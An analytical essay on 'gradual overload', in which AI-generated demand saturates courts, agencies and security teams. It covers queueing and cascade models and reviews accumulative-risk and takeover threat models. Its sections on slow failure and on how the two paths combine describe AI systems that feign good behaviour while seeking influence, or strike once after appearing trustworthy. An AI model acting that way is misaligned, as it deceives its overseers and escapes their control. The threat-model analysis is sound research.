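# Gradual Overload of Defenders and Institutions as a Path to AI Catastrophe

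## What the overload claim says

Gradual overload is a proposed path by which artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to a catastrophe without any single decisive event. On this view, AI adds work faster than security teams, courts, public agencies and the operators of power and water systems can handle it, until their failures begin to make one another worse. The extra work comes from things AI makes easy to produce, including attacks, legal filings, benefit applications, research papers and reports of software flaws. Better-known accounts of AI catastrophe describe something more sudden, such as a highly capable system seizing control. People who take the overload path seriously usually also complain that AI risk researchers give it too little attention.

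### An office with too many reports

A small case is enough to introduce the basic terms. Five people work in an office that assesses safety reports from the public. Each spends seven hours a day on assessments and one hour on upkeep, which means updating the reference files, rechecking old decisions and training newcomers. A report takes three and a half hours, so the office finishes ten a day. For years about eight a day arrived. Now that AI tools have made reports easy to write, twelve do. (The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, have been in much this position with AI-written reports of security flaws.)

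The load on the office is the number of items arriving in a given time multiplied by the effort each needs (Naito 2026, *Flow-by-Flow*). Twelve reports a day at 3.5 hours each make a load of 42 hours a day, and so would ten longer reports at 4.2 hours each. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 surges in demand that officials or other credible sources linked to AI. They classed 50 as growth in the number of requests and 76 as growth in their complexity, with 42 in both groups. In the other 34 cases of growing complexity, requests became harder without a recorded rise in their number, so an agency that only counted requests might not have noticed the change.

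Capacity is the most work the office can complete in that time at its normal standard, here 35 hours a day. Slack is the capacity left over in normal times. When eight reports a day came in, the office had slack for two more, so if a storm brought twenty extra reports, staff cleared them in ten working days. At ten a day the slack is gone. The office still looks healthy, since as many reports leave as arrive, but the storm's twenty reports would now never clear. This is saturation, the state in which load has reached or passed capacity. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, recommends watching how much of a system's ability to respond current events have already used up, because that determines what remains for the next one. Woods also warns that performance can collapse suddenly near this boundary, and that the people in charge tend to misjudge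 where it lies. (Queueing theory supplies formulas for how waits lengthen as load nears capacity.)

If twelve reports arrive each day and the team can handle ten, the backlog of unfinished reports grows by two a day. After a working year of 250 days, it reaches 500, and a new report waits fifty working days for its turn.

The staff can hide some of this. If they skip the daily hour of upkeep, output rises to a little over eleven reports, and for some months the office looks more productive. Meanwhile, the files go out of date and nobody trains the newcomers. Postponing upkeep like this is called deferred maintenance, and it leaves the system weaker than it looks. *Patients and staff perspectives on hospital ward strain*, a systematic review, found a similar pattern in hospitals. Skipped breaks, overtime and working while ill kept wards running in the short term but hid their fragility, and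 the resulting fatigue and staff turnover made the original shortage worse.

### What an overloaded institution can do

An institution that cannot quickly add capacity must let its backlog grow, refuse work, or take less care with each item.

A growing backlog is the most visible of these, and its burden falls on the people waiting. It can also create new work, because people who hear nothing write again, call or apply a second time, and these repeat requests join the same queue.

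Refusing work can mean turning items away or adding friction, which is anything that makes a request harder to submit, such as a fee, a limit or an in-person visit. In 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, a case that Naito cites. Friction is quick to introduce and often works. But it does not distinguish urgent requests from worthless ones, and Schmitz and colleagues point out that it deters poorer and less digitally literate people most. It also does little when requests get longer rather than more numerous. And some institutions cannot refuse at all, because the law requires them to answer.

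Spending less care is the hardest of the three to see from outside. The five assessors could get through twelve reports a day by taking 35 minutes off each one, and the office's published figures would all look fine. Oliva (2001), in *Tradeoffs in Responses to Work Pressure in the Service Industry*, studied this at a back office that handled loans and accounts for twenty London branches of a British bank. When work pressure rose by 5 percent, the staff made up 1.8 points by working harder and 3.2 by giving each order less time. Fourteen of the fifteen loan officers interviewed admitted to skimping on documentation and on selling additional products at busy times. The damage lasted because people came to regard the shortened job as normal. In Oliva's simulation of a lasting 10 percent rise in orders, the office's standard had slipped by 2 percent within five weeks. Managers, who had no reliable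 measure of customer satisfaction, read the shorter times as a gain in productivity and lowered their estimate of the staff they needed, which in time raised the pressure again. Naito reports a parallel in patent offices. When a promotion cuts the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are on average less valid.

Triage, the sorting of work by urgency, greatly affects who gets hurt. As Oliva notes, however, it does not change the total load, so it is not a fourth option.

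The real solution is more capacity, but adding it takes time. At the bank, managers took about four months to revise their estimate of the staff they needed, and hiring took another seven. A new employee began at roughly a third of an experienced colleague's productivity and needed about a year to catch up. If load keeps growing at a compound rate, even a large expansion only delays saturation. Naito calculates that doubling capacity delays it by 2.6 years when load grows 30 percent a year. This assumes that capacity does not also grow at a compound rate. The assumption may fail where AI helps with assessing as well as writing, and much of the disagreement about overload is over whether it fails.

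### Decisive and accumulative paths

Overload is not itself a catastrophe, so the claim needs a threat model, an account of the specific steps by which AI could lead to serious harm. The most familiar threat models describe a decisive path, in which one abrupt, large event, such as a takeover by a highly capable AI, causes the catastrophe. On an accumulative path, many smaller harms weaken society until it cannot absorb a further shock. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws this distinction. Its accumulative hypothesis also includes manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, so overload is only one way harm might accumulate.

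An accumulative path can also end abruptly, and writers differ on where to draw the line between accumulative and decisive failures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes a failure as decisive if it crosses a tipping point and spreads faster than people can respond, even if the underlying vulnerability had built up beforehand. Its small-scale example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated traders reacting to one another wiped a trillion dollars off the market in minutes. Kasirzadeh's distinction suits overload better because it depends on why a system could no longer withstand a shock it would once have survived, just as the office could absorb the storm's twenty extra reports only while it had slack.

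The word "catastrophe" also covers two very different outcomes. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible, and their examples include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that a financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster would not by itself wipe out humanity, because people live in many places and circumstances, and some could adapt. Anyone who argues for an existential outcome must therefore also explain why recovery would fail. Overload might help explain this, since the institutions it wears down include those that would organise a recovery, but the size of the disaster is not enough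 to establish it.

### Four claims in one

What people call the overload claim combines four statements:

1. AI raises load faster than capacity.
2. Overload compounds and spreads, and institutions do not simply absorb it.
3. The compounding could reach catastrophic scale.
4. AI threat models give this path too little weight.

A reader could accept any one of these and reject the next, so each needs a test of its own.

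The statement about load and capacity is the most ordinary and the easiest to check. One reason to expect it to hold, at least for a while, is that those who add to the load can adopt AI faster than those who must handle it. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who represent themselves in American federal courts, notes that litigants can start using cheap public tools at once, while procurement rules, ethics standards and worries about reliability may slow the courts down. This lag could be temporary. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) argues for closing it in science by having AI run a paper's code and repeat its experiments, so that reviewers' capacity grows along with the number of claims they must check.

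But load can exceed capacity without the problem compounding, and Schmitz and colleagues read their evidence roughly this way. They think AI-driven surges are probably widespread, though their method cannot prove the cause and some of the increases began before ChatGPT appeared. They find the strain moderate so far, and they expect fees, limits and similar measures to contain most of it, as they did in earlier surges. These measures reduce the public's access to services, which is a real harm, but not one that spreads from institution to institution. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more generally that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them, such as people noticing, organising and fighting back. How much this helps probably depends on which of the three responses an institution has chosen.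 A two-year queue makes voters angry, but they may never protest if a court reads each file a little less closely, because nobody outside the court can tell.

Overload compounds only if the work returns or moves elsewhere. All three responses can cause this. Delay leads to repeat requests, people refused by one office turn to another, and careless decisions lead to appeals and corrections. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes a transfer of this kind in research, where the checking that authors skip when they use AI passes to reviewers on submission. A cascade occurs when one failure shifts load to other parts or systems and makes them fail too.

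Even a real cascade may stop far short of catastrophe. The decline at Oliva's lending centre was self-reinforcing, but the bank's loss was in sales. Peer review could fail across whole disciplines, or a country's benefit system could stop working for a year, and cause great suffering without killing anywhere near a tenth of humanity. To become catastrophic, the overload has to reach systems that keep people alive, in many countries at about the same time, and outlast governments' emergency measures. This seems to me the least secure of the four steps.

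The complaint about threat models is a different kind of claim, because it concerns what researchers pay attention to. If a catastrophe through overload is possible but very unlikely, a threat model that spends only a paragraph on it may be giving it the right amount of attention. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives reasons to suspect a bias against slow harms. They offer no striking event to picture, it is hard to say what caused them, and it is hard to choose what to measure and for how long. The paper calls the result "trajectory neglect". Its argument makes neglect plausible but doesn't measure it, and its main examples are flattery, manipulation and loss of privacy in conversations with chatbots. Researchers could neglect those harms and still give overload enough attention, or the reverse. The complaint could also be correct even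 if overload never causes a catastrophe, because threat models are supposed to cover serious harms that fall well short of one.

### Overload and replacement

Overload is easy to confuse with another slow path, in which AI takes over the work that people do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the standard account in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human labour and thought to run. Once AI does that work better and more cheaply, these institutions no longer need people, and people gradually lose control of them.

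Replacing people with AI produces almost the opposite symptoms. An overloaded court still depends on its judges but has too few of them, so cases pile up. If AI had replaced the judges, the court might have no backlog, but nobody could make it answer to the public. Hiring more people helps with overload but does nothing about the pressure to replace them. The two problems also interact, since the obvious way to handle too much AI-written work is to have AI process it. In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments responded with AI tools, though nearly always for a single step such as sorting comments or spotting forged medical certificates. Governments that took this much further would be relieving overload by replacing their staff.

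The literature often fails to distinguish overload from the displacement of human labour by AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as a series of lesser disruptions that weaken resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. That definition fits overload well, but the pathway the paper then models begins with AI displacing human labour. Jedlička likewise criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit as representatives of one class. Because overload and displacement are different, evidence that AI is displacing workers does not count as evidence of overload, and in a given institution it may be evidence against it.

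### Kinds of evidence

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that support for one step of a pathway is not support for the whole, and the four statements call for different kinds of evidence. Philosophical argument can show that catastrophe by accumulation is a coherent possibility, but not how likely it is. Mathematical models identify the conditions under which overload spreads, but don't establish whether those conditions hold. Records of neglected physical infrastructure and studies of technical debt (the extra work that quick software choices create later) document damage that built up over years, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. Sudden surges in demand at hospitals and benefit offices come closest to an experiment on overload itself, but a surge from an epidemic or a recession eventually passes and one from AI may not. Observations from 2025 and 2026 do concern AI, but they cover a short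 period in which many institutions were only beginning to respond. Surveys and published threat models show how much weight experts and companies give to slow overload, but how much it deserves depends on the other evidence.

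## Philosophical arguments for catastrophe by accumulation

Philosophers and AI researchers have argued for several years that smaller harms could accumulate into a catastrophe. They disagree about what would cause the damage, and only some think overload would play a large part.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh begins with a definition from Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk. Ord wrote in 2020 that by catastrophe he meant "a single decisive event", and that a true existential catastrophe must be the moment in history when humanity failed. Kasirzadeh considers this the standard view and objects that it overlooks catastrophes with many small causes.

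Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative path to climate change, where no single emission matters much. In her account, it ends when a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Researchers usually class the harms that build up, such as disinformation, surveillance and job losses, as ethical or social risks, and many people treat these separately from extinction. In a 2023 CNN interview, for example, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, who studies AI ethics, were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks this separation is a mistake because extinction may come about through these harms.

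Kasirzadeh disagrees with Ord less than she appears to. Ord's wording concerns the moment when humanity's fate becomes fixed, and a slow process can also have such a moment. In Kasirzadeh's account, it comes when the trigger occurs. The decisive and accumulative hypotheses differ over the cause. In the decisive hypothesis, a single superintelligent system extends its influence everywhere and meets no resistance. In the accumulative hypothesis, many ordinary AI systems each disrupt part of society and together weaken its ability to correct itself.

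To explain how small disruptions could grow, Kasirzadeh takes four steps from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another:

1. A perturbation starts the process. It could be a bug in one AI model.
2. Propagation carries the effects to other systems, as when one trading error sets off a chain of automated trades.
3. Amplification makes them larger. One AI system's mistake may become another's input, or a failed component may overload its neighbours.
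4. In a transition, the whole system passes a threshold and changes abruptly, like a glass that shatters under rising pressure.

Her support for these steps is uneven. For propagation and amplification she cites real cases and published research, including the blackouts of 2003 in North America and Europe. These establish that tightly connected systems can fail in this way. It is a conjecture that AI's effects on the economy, politics and the military are connected tightly enough to do the same, and she supports it mainly with examples of what might happen. The transition has the least behind it. Kasirzadeh sets aside how anyone would locate the threshold and leaves simulations to later work. (Formal models of cascades take up part of that task.)

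### The 2040 scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, by 2040 AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent of people control over 70 percent of the world's wealth.

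Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Unstable markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail under the unusual conditions. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a common response. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may collapse permanently.

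The scenario is a flawed test of the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh says that a fragile society could succumb to a modest shock, but losing the grid on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. To isolate the effect of accumulation, the scenario would need a shock that would destroy a weakened society but not a healthy one. Overload also plays only a small part, appearing when governments have no attention to spare for one another. Most of the earlier damage comes from mistrust, inequality and insecure devices.

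Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when it spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could become global but not why it would be permanent, and economies recovered from the pandemic. A second possible objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that admitting the complexity is an advantage, because regulators then know to watch for combined effects. That is a fair reason to monitor them, but a hypothesis that yields few predictions is hard to refute.

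She concludes that there is no inherent reason to find the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That conclusion doesn't establish how plausible either one is. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses the distinction between them to argue that a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne of how humanity might survive AI omits some of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

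### Bales's polycrisis model

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by more concrete steps. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse, and the model consists of three claims about it.

HARMS is the claim that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm. Bales's list includes cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. HARMS is the easiest claim to accept because only some of these harms have to occur for it to be true.

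INTERACTION is the claim that these harms together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Bales argues that this happens because some harms reduce society's capacity to respond to any harm, a general mechanism that avoids the need to argue pair by pair. Suppose two cyberattacks would each cost a country £10 billion if its specialists could deal with them separately. If the first attack ties up all the specialists, the second may run for weeks and cost £30 billion, bringing the total to £40 billion instead of £20 billion.

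Bales describes four ways in which AI could reduce this capacity. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state. Rich people could buy protection from the harms and lose interest in stopping them. Disinformation could prevent agreement about what to do. And dealing with AI's harms could use up the staff and money that other problems need, until institutions can no longer cope. Bales calls this kind of overload "exhaustion of societal capacity" and gives the example of Covid, which at its peaks left Britain's health systems with little spare capacity. Frequent disasters can also cause "disaster fatigue", in which people become defeatist and make poor use of the resources they still have.

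CATASTROPHE is the claim that the combined harm could cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. Bales sees three main routes. A few people, companies or states could gain lasting control of the world, people could hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody steers the result, or AI systems could seize power. Institutional overload is not itself one of these routes, but it contributes to all of them by weakening the bodies that would otherwise intervene. Bales mentions only in a footnote that a society with less capacity would be more vulnerable to a pandemic or a nuclear war, although that may be the most direct route from overload to mass death.

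Bales claims only that the model is plausible enough to investigate, just as NASA studies how a mission could fail without expecting it to fail. The paper therefore concentrates on what could go wrong, and does not consider whether AI might help the defenders of computer systems more than it helps attackers, or make governments more capable. This is a reasonable way to explore a worst case, but it cannot establish that saturation will occur, because AI may raise the capacity of defenders and institutions as well as their load. Bales acknowledges that a full evaluation would have to show that AI's benefits don't prevent the harms.

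### Whether Bales's assumptions still hold

The model also depends on three assumptions that Bales makes about the coming decades. The first is that power remains divided, so that no single actor can defy the rest of the world. The second is that change, though fast, stays slow enough for people to keep up with, at least if they use AI tools and make their institutions more agile. The third is that AI agents become common without any of them pursuing a goal without limit, like the imagined AI that conquers the world to make paperclips.

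Power has stayed divided among AI developers since Bales finished the paper in February 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newest model roughly tied with the Anthropic model that had set a record on Epoch's capabilities index earlier that month.

The assumption about agents is harder to judge. METR, which evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic in October 2026 that the risk of catastrophic harm from the company's misaligned models was low (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). But METR's main reason was that the models' capabilities were still limited, which may change.

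The pace of change looks like the biggest problem. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Catastrophe through Chaos*, expected AI systems in 2026 to complete engineering tasks that take a person eight hours. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that public models could complete software tasks of up to 27 hours half the time. Hobbhahn meant reliable success, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. METR also found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The bank that Oliva studied needed about eleven months to recognise a staff shortage and hire more people, and at METR's rate the tasks would become about eight times as long in that time. Longer tasks don't translate directly into more work for institutions, but a manager who plans staffing a year ahead has little idea what AI systems will be sending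 the institution by then.

Faster change makes overload more likely because institutions have less time to add capacity, but it also gives slow harms less time to build up before something decisive happens. Bales allows that the assumptions might hold only briefly, but replies that getting through even a short period well could be important. Some harms need less time than others. In Oliva's simulation, an overworked office began to lower its standards within five weeks, whereas unrest caused by growing inequality would presumably take years. If the period is short, overload is one of the few parts of the polycrisis that could still happen in time.

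### Spirals and the point of no return

*Disempowerment spirals*, an essay by Raymond Douglas and Owen Cotton-Barratt, argues that people may fail to stop a gradual catastrophe because some threats damage the ability to respond to them. For example, a criminal gang that is taking over a city intimidates witnesses and corrupts the police. Prosecutions become harder, so the gang grows stronger and can intimidate and corrupt more people. HIV similarly destroys the immune system that should fight it.

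The essay divides the ability to respond into reasoning capacity (noticing a problem and working out what to do), implementation capacity (doing it) and coordination capacity (getting people to do it together). Overload reduces implementation capacity most directly, because the staff are busy, but it can also affect the other two. If the five people assessing safety reports stop rechecking old decisions to process more new ones, they lose their way of finding out that their assessments have got worse. Two agencies with long backlogs will also find little time to plan together.

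Damage to a defense usually weakens it against other threats too. People with HIV die of infections that a healthy immune system would have fought off. In the same way, an office that is behind on trivial reports will be late in handling a report of something dangerous.

The most useful idea in the essay is the critical threshold, after which the victim cannot regain control without outside help, and which typically comes well before collapse. A business may pass it when the employees who could have repaired its culture leave, long before it runs out of money. Overload could also push an institution past it. The office needs another assessor, but a newcomer might start at about a third of an experienced colleague's productivity, as new employees did at Oliva's bank. If one of the five assessors spends half of each day training the newcomer, the office loses one finished report a day and gains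 two-thirds of one, so the backlog grows faster for a while. If the office cannot absorb that loss, its managers cannot clear the backlog by hiring, even though it still finishes almost ten reports a day.

The argument depends heavily on the words "without outside help". A ministry can lend staff to one failing office, and a national government can rescue a city, but there is no outside body to rescue humanity as a whole. A spiral that reached every country would therefore be far more dangerous than a local one. It would also be harder to start, since institutions with spare capacity can help those that have none. AI is more likely than most local disasters to cause trouble everywhere at once, because the same tools reach offices everywhere within months. The analogy with HIV can't settle whether that would be enough to push whole societies past a threshold.

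Douglas and Cotton-Barratt suspect that most existential risks have something of this form, but admit, "We don't have a tight argument". They note that humanity now has a fair amount of control over its environment, and that it is easier to find stories in which people lose this control almost continuously than abruptly. Li and colleagues, by contrast, think slow harms are harder to picture. How easy a story is to imagine is probably a poor guide to how likely it is.

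### Slow failures that need little overload

Two well-known accounts of slow failure depend much less on overload. In the essay *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes two problems that could develop together. One is that AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that are easy to measure. A police force can reduce reported crime without preventing crime, and a company can raise its profits by manipulating customers. At first people notice such failures and correct the measures. Eventually correcting them becomes too complex for human reasoning, which is the only point where the account involves something like overload.

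The other problem Christiano describes is that training may produce AI systems that seek influence and behave well only while that serves them. In his scenario, some automated systems fail during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The disturbance pushes others outside the conditions they were trained for, and the failures cascade. Overload might make this happen sooner by leaving less capacity for recovery. Christiano says the cascade differs from an ordinary accident mainly because it leaves behind powerful influence-seeking systems that people probably cannot remove. Much of the argument depends on those systems.

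Kulveit and colleagues, writing about AI replacing people, point out that the problem can move from one institution to another. If AI takes most jobs and the government taxes the profits to pay everyone an income, people can buy what they need. But the state no longer depends on their taxes, while they depend on its payments, so it has less reason to listen to them. This is similar to overloaded offices passing work to one another, except that dependence moves instead of work.

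Overload has a minor role in their paper. Regulators may adapt more slowly than AI develops, and new forms of manipulation may appear faster than people learn to resist them. But the argument about replacement would survive even if every institution had unlimited capacity, whereas Bales's argument from exhaustion would fail.

### Objections to the slow accounts

A common objection is that institutions defend themselves once something harms them. Governments paid limited attention to airport security before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and transformed it afterwards. Jedlička thinks that gradual scenarios neglect such reactions and calls their forecasts "rather unlikely".

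Most replies question whether anyone would recognise when to react. Li and colleagues point out that harm can build up without any single event clearly breaking a requirement. Christiano adds that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never experience a medium-sized one that prompts serious reform. Institutions may also lack the resources to react. The response to September 11 required money, staff and political attention for one identifiable threat. A government facing six problems at once would have to take the staff for each response from the other five. The objection is strong when a single visible harm arrives while institutions have spare capacity, but weaker when several harms arrive together.

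Another objection is that a sudden attack is the greater danger. An AI that wanted power would do better to appear trustworthy and strike once than to encroach on people gradually and give them time to organise, and institutions learn nothing from a blow that destroys them in a day. This may well be right about an AI with a plan. But overload doesn't require one, since the people who submit AI-written complaints and applications have ordinary reasons of their own. The objection ranks one danger above another without showing that the lesser one is unlikely. (Surveys show which scenarios experts consider most likely.)

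The most damaging criticism of stories of slow failure is that they don't explain why a world full of capable AI would end in ruin. If AI systems have good judgement and people can control them, the systems might handle complexity better than human officials do, and society would then become easier to govern.

The writers concede part of this. Bales and Kasirzadeh both ask for further research, and Christiano says that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be unlikely. That is a reasonable defence of a vague story, but it doesn't supply the missing steps. Bales defends each of the three claims as plausible, yet the catastrophe requires all of them together. Suppose HARMS has a 90 percent chance of being true, INTERACTION has a 50 percent chance if HARMS is true, and CATASTROPHE has a 5 percent chance if both are. The probability of all three is then about 2 percent, which would be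 alarming for an existential catastrophe. If the last figure were one in ten thousand, the total would fall below one in twenty thousand. These numbers are invented, and the philosophical arguments don't establish which of them is closer to the truth.

### How the two paths combine

The argument for taking overload seriously is stronger if overload doesn't have to cause the catastrophe by itself. Skeptics of AI takeover often say that an AI would have to be extremely capable and extremely intent on power, and that people with their own AI tools could resist it. Bales replies that this assumes a functioning society. In a polycrisis, power may already be concentrated in a few hands, so an AI could gain a great deal by capturing very little. (Some people give this as the reason Spain found it easier to conquer much of South America than North America, where power was more dispersed.) A weakened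 society would also be slower to recognise the danger, agree to act, choose a strategy and carry it out. A less capable AI could therefore succeed, and even one only moderately interested in power might consider the attempt worth the risk.

Bales considers whether a polycrisis might instead make people more wary of AI, but doubts that this would compensate for the lost capacity. Christiano similarly argues that an unrecoverable catastrophe would probably happen during a period of heightened vulnerability, because that is when recovery first becomes impossible.

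Hobbhahn describes a case that combines the two paths from the start. Over six months to three years, AI advances from transforming the economy to exceeding human ability in everything. War, misuse, power grabs and rogue AI all become serious possibilities at about the same time, and governments without detailed plans have to make decisions under pressure. Eventually one of these dangers causes an irreversible catastrophe. That event is decisive, but leaders fail to prevent it partly because they run out of time and attention.

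Overload changes whether an AI takeover succeeds only if the AI is capable enough to defeat an overloaded society but not a healthy one. An AI that is improving quickly may not stay in that range for long. If overload halved the capability needed for a takeover, and capability doubled every 3.6 months, as the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doing, the danger would arrive 3.6 months earlier. If progress slowed, or if defenders improved almost as fast as attackers, AI could remain in that range for years, and the state of courts, hospitals and security teams then could decide the outcome.

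## Mathematical models of overload and its spread

If overload can decide whether a society withstands a shock, it matters how overload develops as load rises. Mathematical models show that load can grow steadily for years with little effect on delays, until a small increase makes them very long. The models also identify the conditions under which one failure causes others. Most of them come from telephone exchanges, computer networks and power grids, where load and capacity are much easier to measure than in a court or a benefit office.

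### How waits grow near capacity

The simplest model of a queue has one worker, or a team treated as one worker, who takes items in order of arrival. Items arrive at random, and the time each one needs also varies at random. The average time from an item's arrival to its completion is then

average time = 1 / (capacity − load)

Suppose capacity is 10 items a day, as in the office that assesses safety reports. At a load of 5 items a day, the average time is 0.2 days. At 9 it is 1 day, and at 9.9 it is 10 days. At 10 or more, the average keeps growing without limit for as long as the load stays there.

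The effect of a 10 percent rise in load therefore depends on the starting load. A rise from 5 to 5.5 items a day adds about a fiftieth of a day, too little to notice, while a rise from 9 to 9.9 adds nine days.

Waits appear before load reaches capacity because work arrives unevenly. On a quiet day the staff run out of items, and they cannot save the idle hours for a busy day. John Kingman, a British mathematician, published a formula in 1961 that shows how much this matters. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give it in this form:

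wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (a + s)/2 × T

Here ρ is load divided by capacity, and T is the average time to handle one item. The letter a measures how irregular the gaps between arrivals are (their variance divided by the square of their average), and s measures the same for handling times. The formula is an approximation that becomes exact as load nears capacity, and it covers only the wait before handling starts. In the simplest queue a and s both equal 1, so at a load of 9 the wait is 9 × 1 × 0.1, or 0.9 days. Adding 0.1 days for handling gives the one day calculated above.

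If the same items arrive in bunches, so that a rises to 4, the wait at a load of 9 becomes 2.25 days, and a load of 7.8 is enough to cause the 0.9-day wait that previously occurred at 9. Bunching therefore has the same effect as losing spare capacity, even when the average load stays the same. AI may well increase bunching, since one person with an AI tool can file a month's worth of complaints in an afternoon. But variability alone can't make a queue grow without limit, which happens only when the average load reaches capacity.

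### Work that comes back

Load can reach capacity without any rise in demand if delays or errors create more work. This extra work is called retry load. Suppose eight new items arrive each day at the office that can complete ten. Normally an item takes half a day on average, and all is well. Now suppose that long waits lead people to apply again, and that a quarter of all arriving items, repeats included, come back. The eight new items produce two repeats, the two repeats produce half a repeat, and so on. The total load L is the new items plus a quarter of itself:

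L = 8 + 0.25L, so L = 8/0.75 ≈ 10.7

The office is now overloaded, although the public needs no more from it than before.

In this model, an office becomes overloaded when the share of items that return exceeds the share of its capacity that was slack. An office with a load of 5 can tolerate half of all items returning. At 8 it can tolerate a fifth, at 9 a tenth, and at 9.9 one in a hundred. So growth in demand can cause a failure before it uses up all the slack, once the remaining slack is too small to absorb an ordinary rate of returns.

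Whether the office recovers also depends on the size of the surge. Suppose people reapply only when the wait exceeds five days, which at ten items a day means a backlog of more than 50 items. A surge of 20 extra items causes a two-day wait, nobody reapplies, and the staff clear the extra work in ten days. After a surge of 60, the wait reaches six days and people start to reapply, so load rises to 10.7 items a day. The backlog then grows by two-thirds of an item a day even though the surge is over, and reaches about 227 items after a working year of 250 days.

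Help is much more effective if it comes early. Someone who can complete one extra item a day would bring a backlog of 60 down to 50 in 30 working days. People would then stop reapplying, and the office could clear the rest alone. If the same help came a year later, it would take 530 working days to bring the backlog down to 50. A backlog of 50 is a simple example of the critical threshold that Douglas and Cotton-Barratt describe, beyond which recovery requires outside help.

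This assumes that a repeat takes as long as a new item. If staff recognise repeats and deal with them in a tenth of the time, the load is equivalent to only about 8.3 new items and the office recovers without help. Repeats are more dangerous when they need full attention, as appeals do, or when staff cannot recognise them, as might happen with complaints that AI has reworded.

### Metastable failures in computing

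Engineers have studied this kind of failure closely in distributed systems, which are services that run on many computers at once. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named it metastable failure. The paper describes these failures as severe events that nothing in a system's past points to, and that are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

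*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) explains metastable failures with three states. A stable system has a low enough load to recover from temporary overloads. A vulnerable system copes with its normal load, but a large enough disturbance can push it into the metastable state, in which it does very little useful work even after the disturbance has ended. In the paper's example, a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference temporarily cuts its capacity to 600. Programs that receive no answer resend their requests, which doubles the load to 1,400, so the service is still overloaded when its capacity returns to 1,000.

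Companies often run their systems in the vulnerable state deliberately because it is cheaper. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support a service receiving 3,000 if a cache, which stores recent answers, answers nine out of ten. If the cache fails, the database receives all 3,000, ten times what it can handle. A public office may look efficient for the same reason if its managers have cut staff until nobody is ever idle.

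Huang and colleagues studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, mostly through public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. In over 55 percent of cases, engineers dropped or restricted requests to end the overload. At least four of the fifteen major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable failures, and one such failure at IBM lasted more than three days. These failures recur in large, well-run systems, but they are a small minority of incidents, since the researchers read hundreds of reports to find them.

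The internet suffered an early collapse from overload in October 1986. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) reports that the speed of a connection between two sites in Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Computers were resending data when they received no acknowledgement in time. The standard method for setting how long they waited worked only up to about 30 percent of the network's capacity, and above that level they resent data that was merely late. A later collapse occurred when the network was running at 75 percent of capacity.

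The engineer John Nagle had described the danger in an earlier memo, *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (RFC Editor, 1984). He had produced a collapse experimentally and warned, "This condition is stable." It seldom occurred in the large networks of the time because they had substantial excess capacity.

Jacobson's solution was to make senders slow down. A computer that lost data halved the amount it had in transit, then increased it again in small steps. This worked without enlarging the network, but engineers had to rewrite the senders' software. Courts don't have that kind of control over the people who write to them. The closest equivalent for AI-written requests might be a limit that AI companies build into their products.

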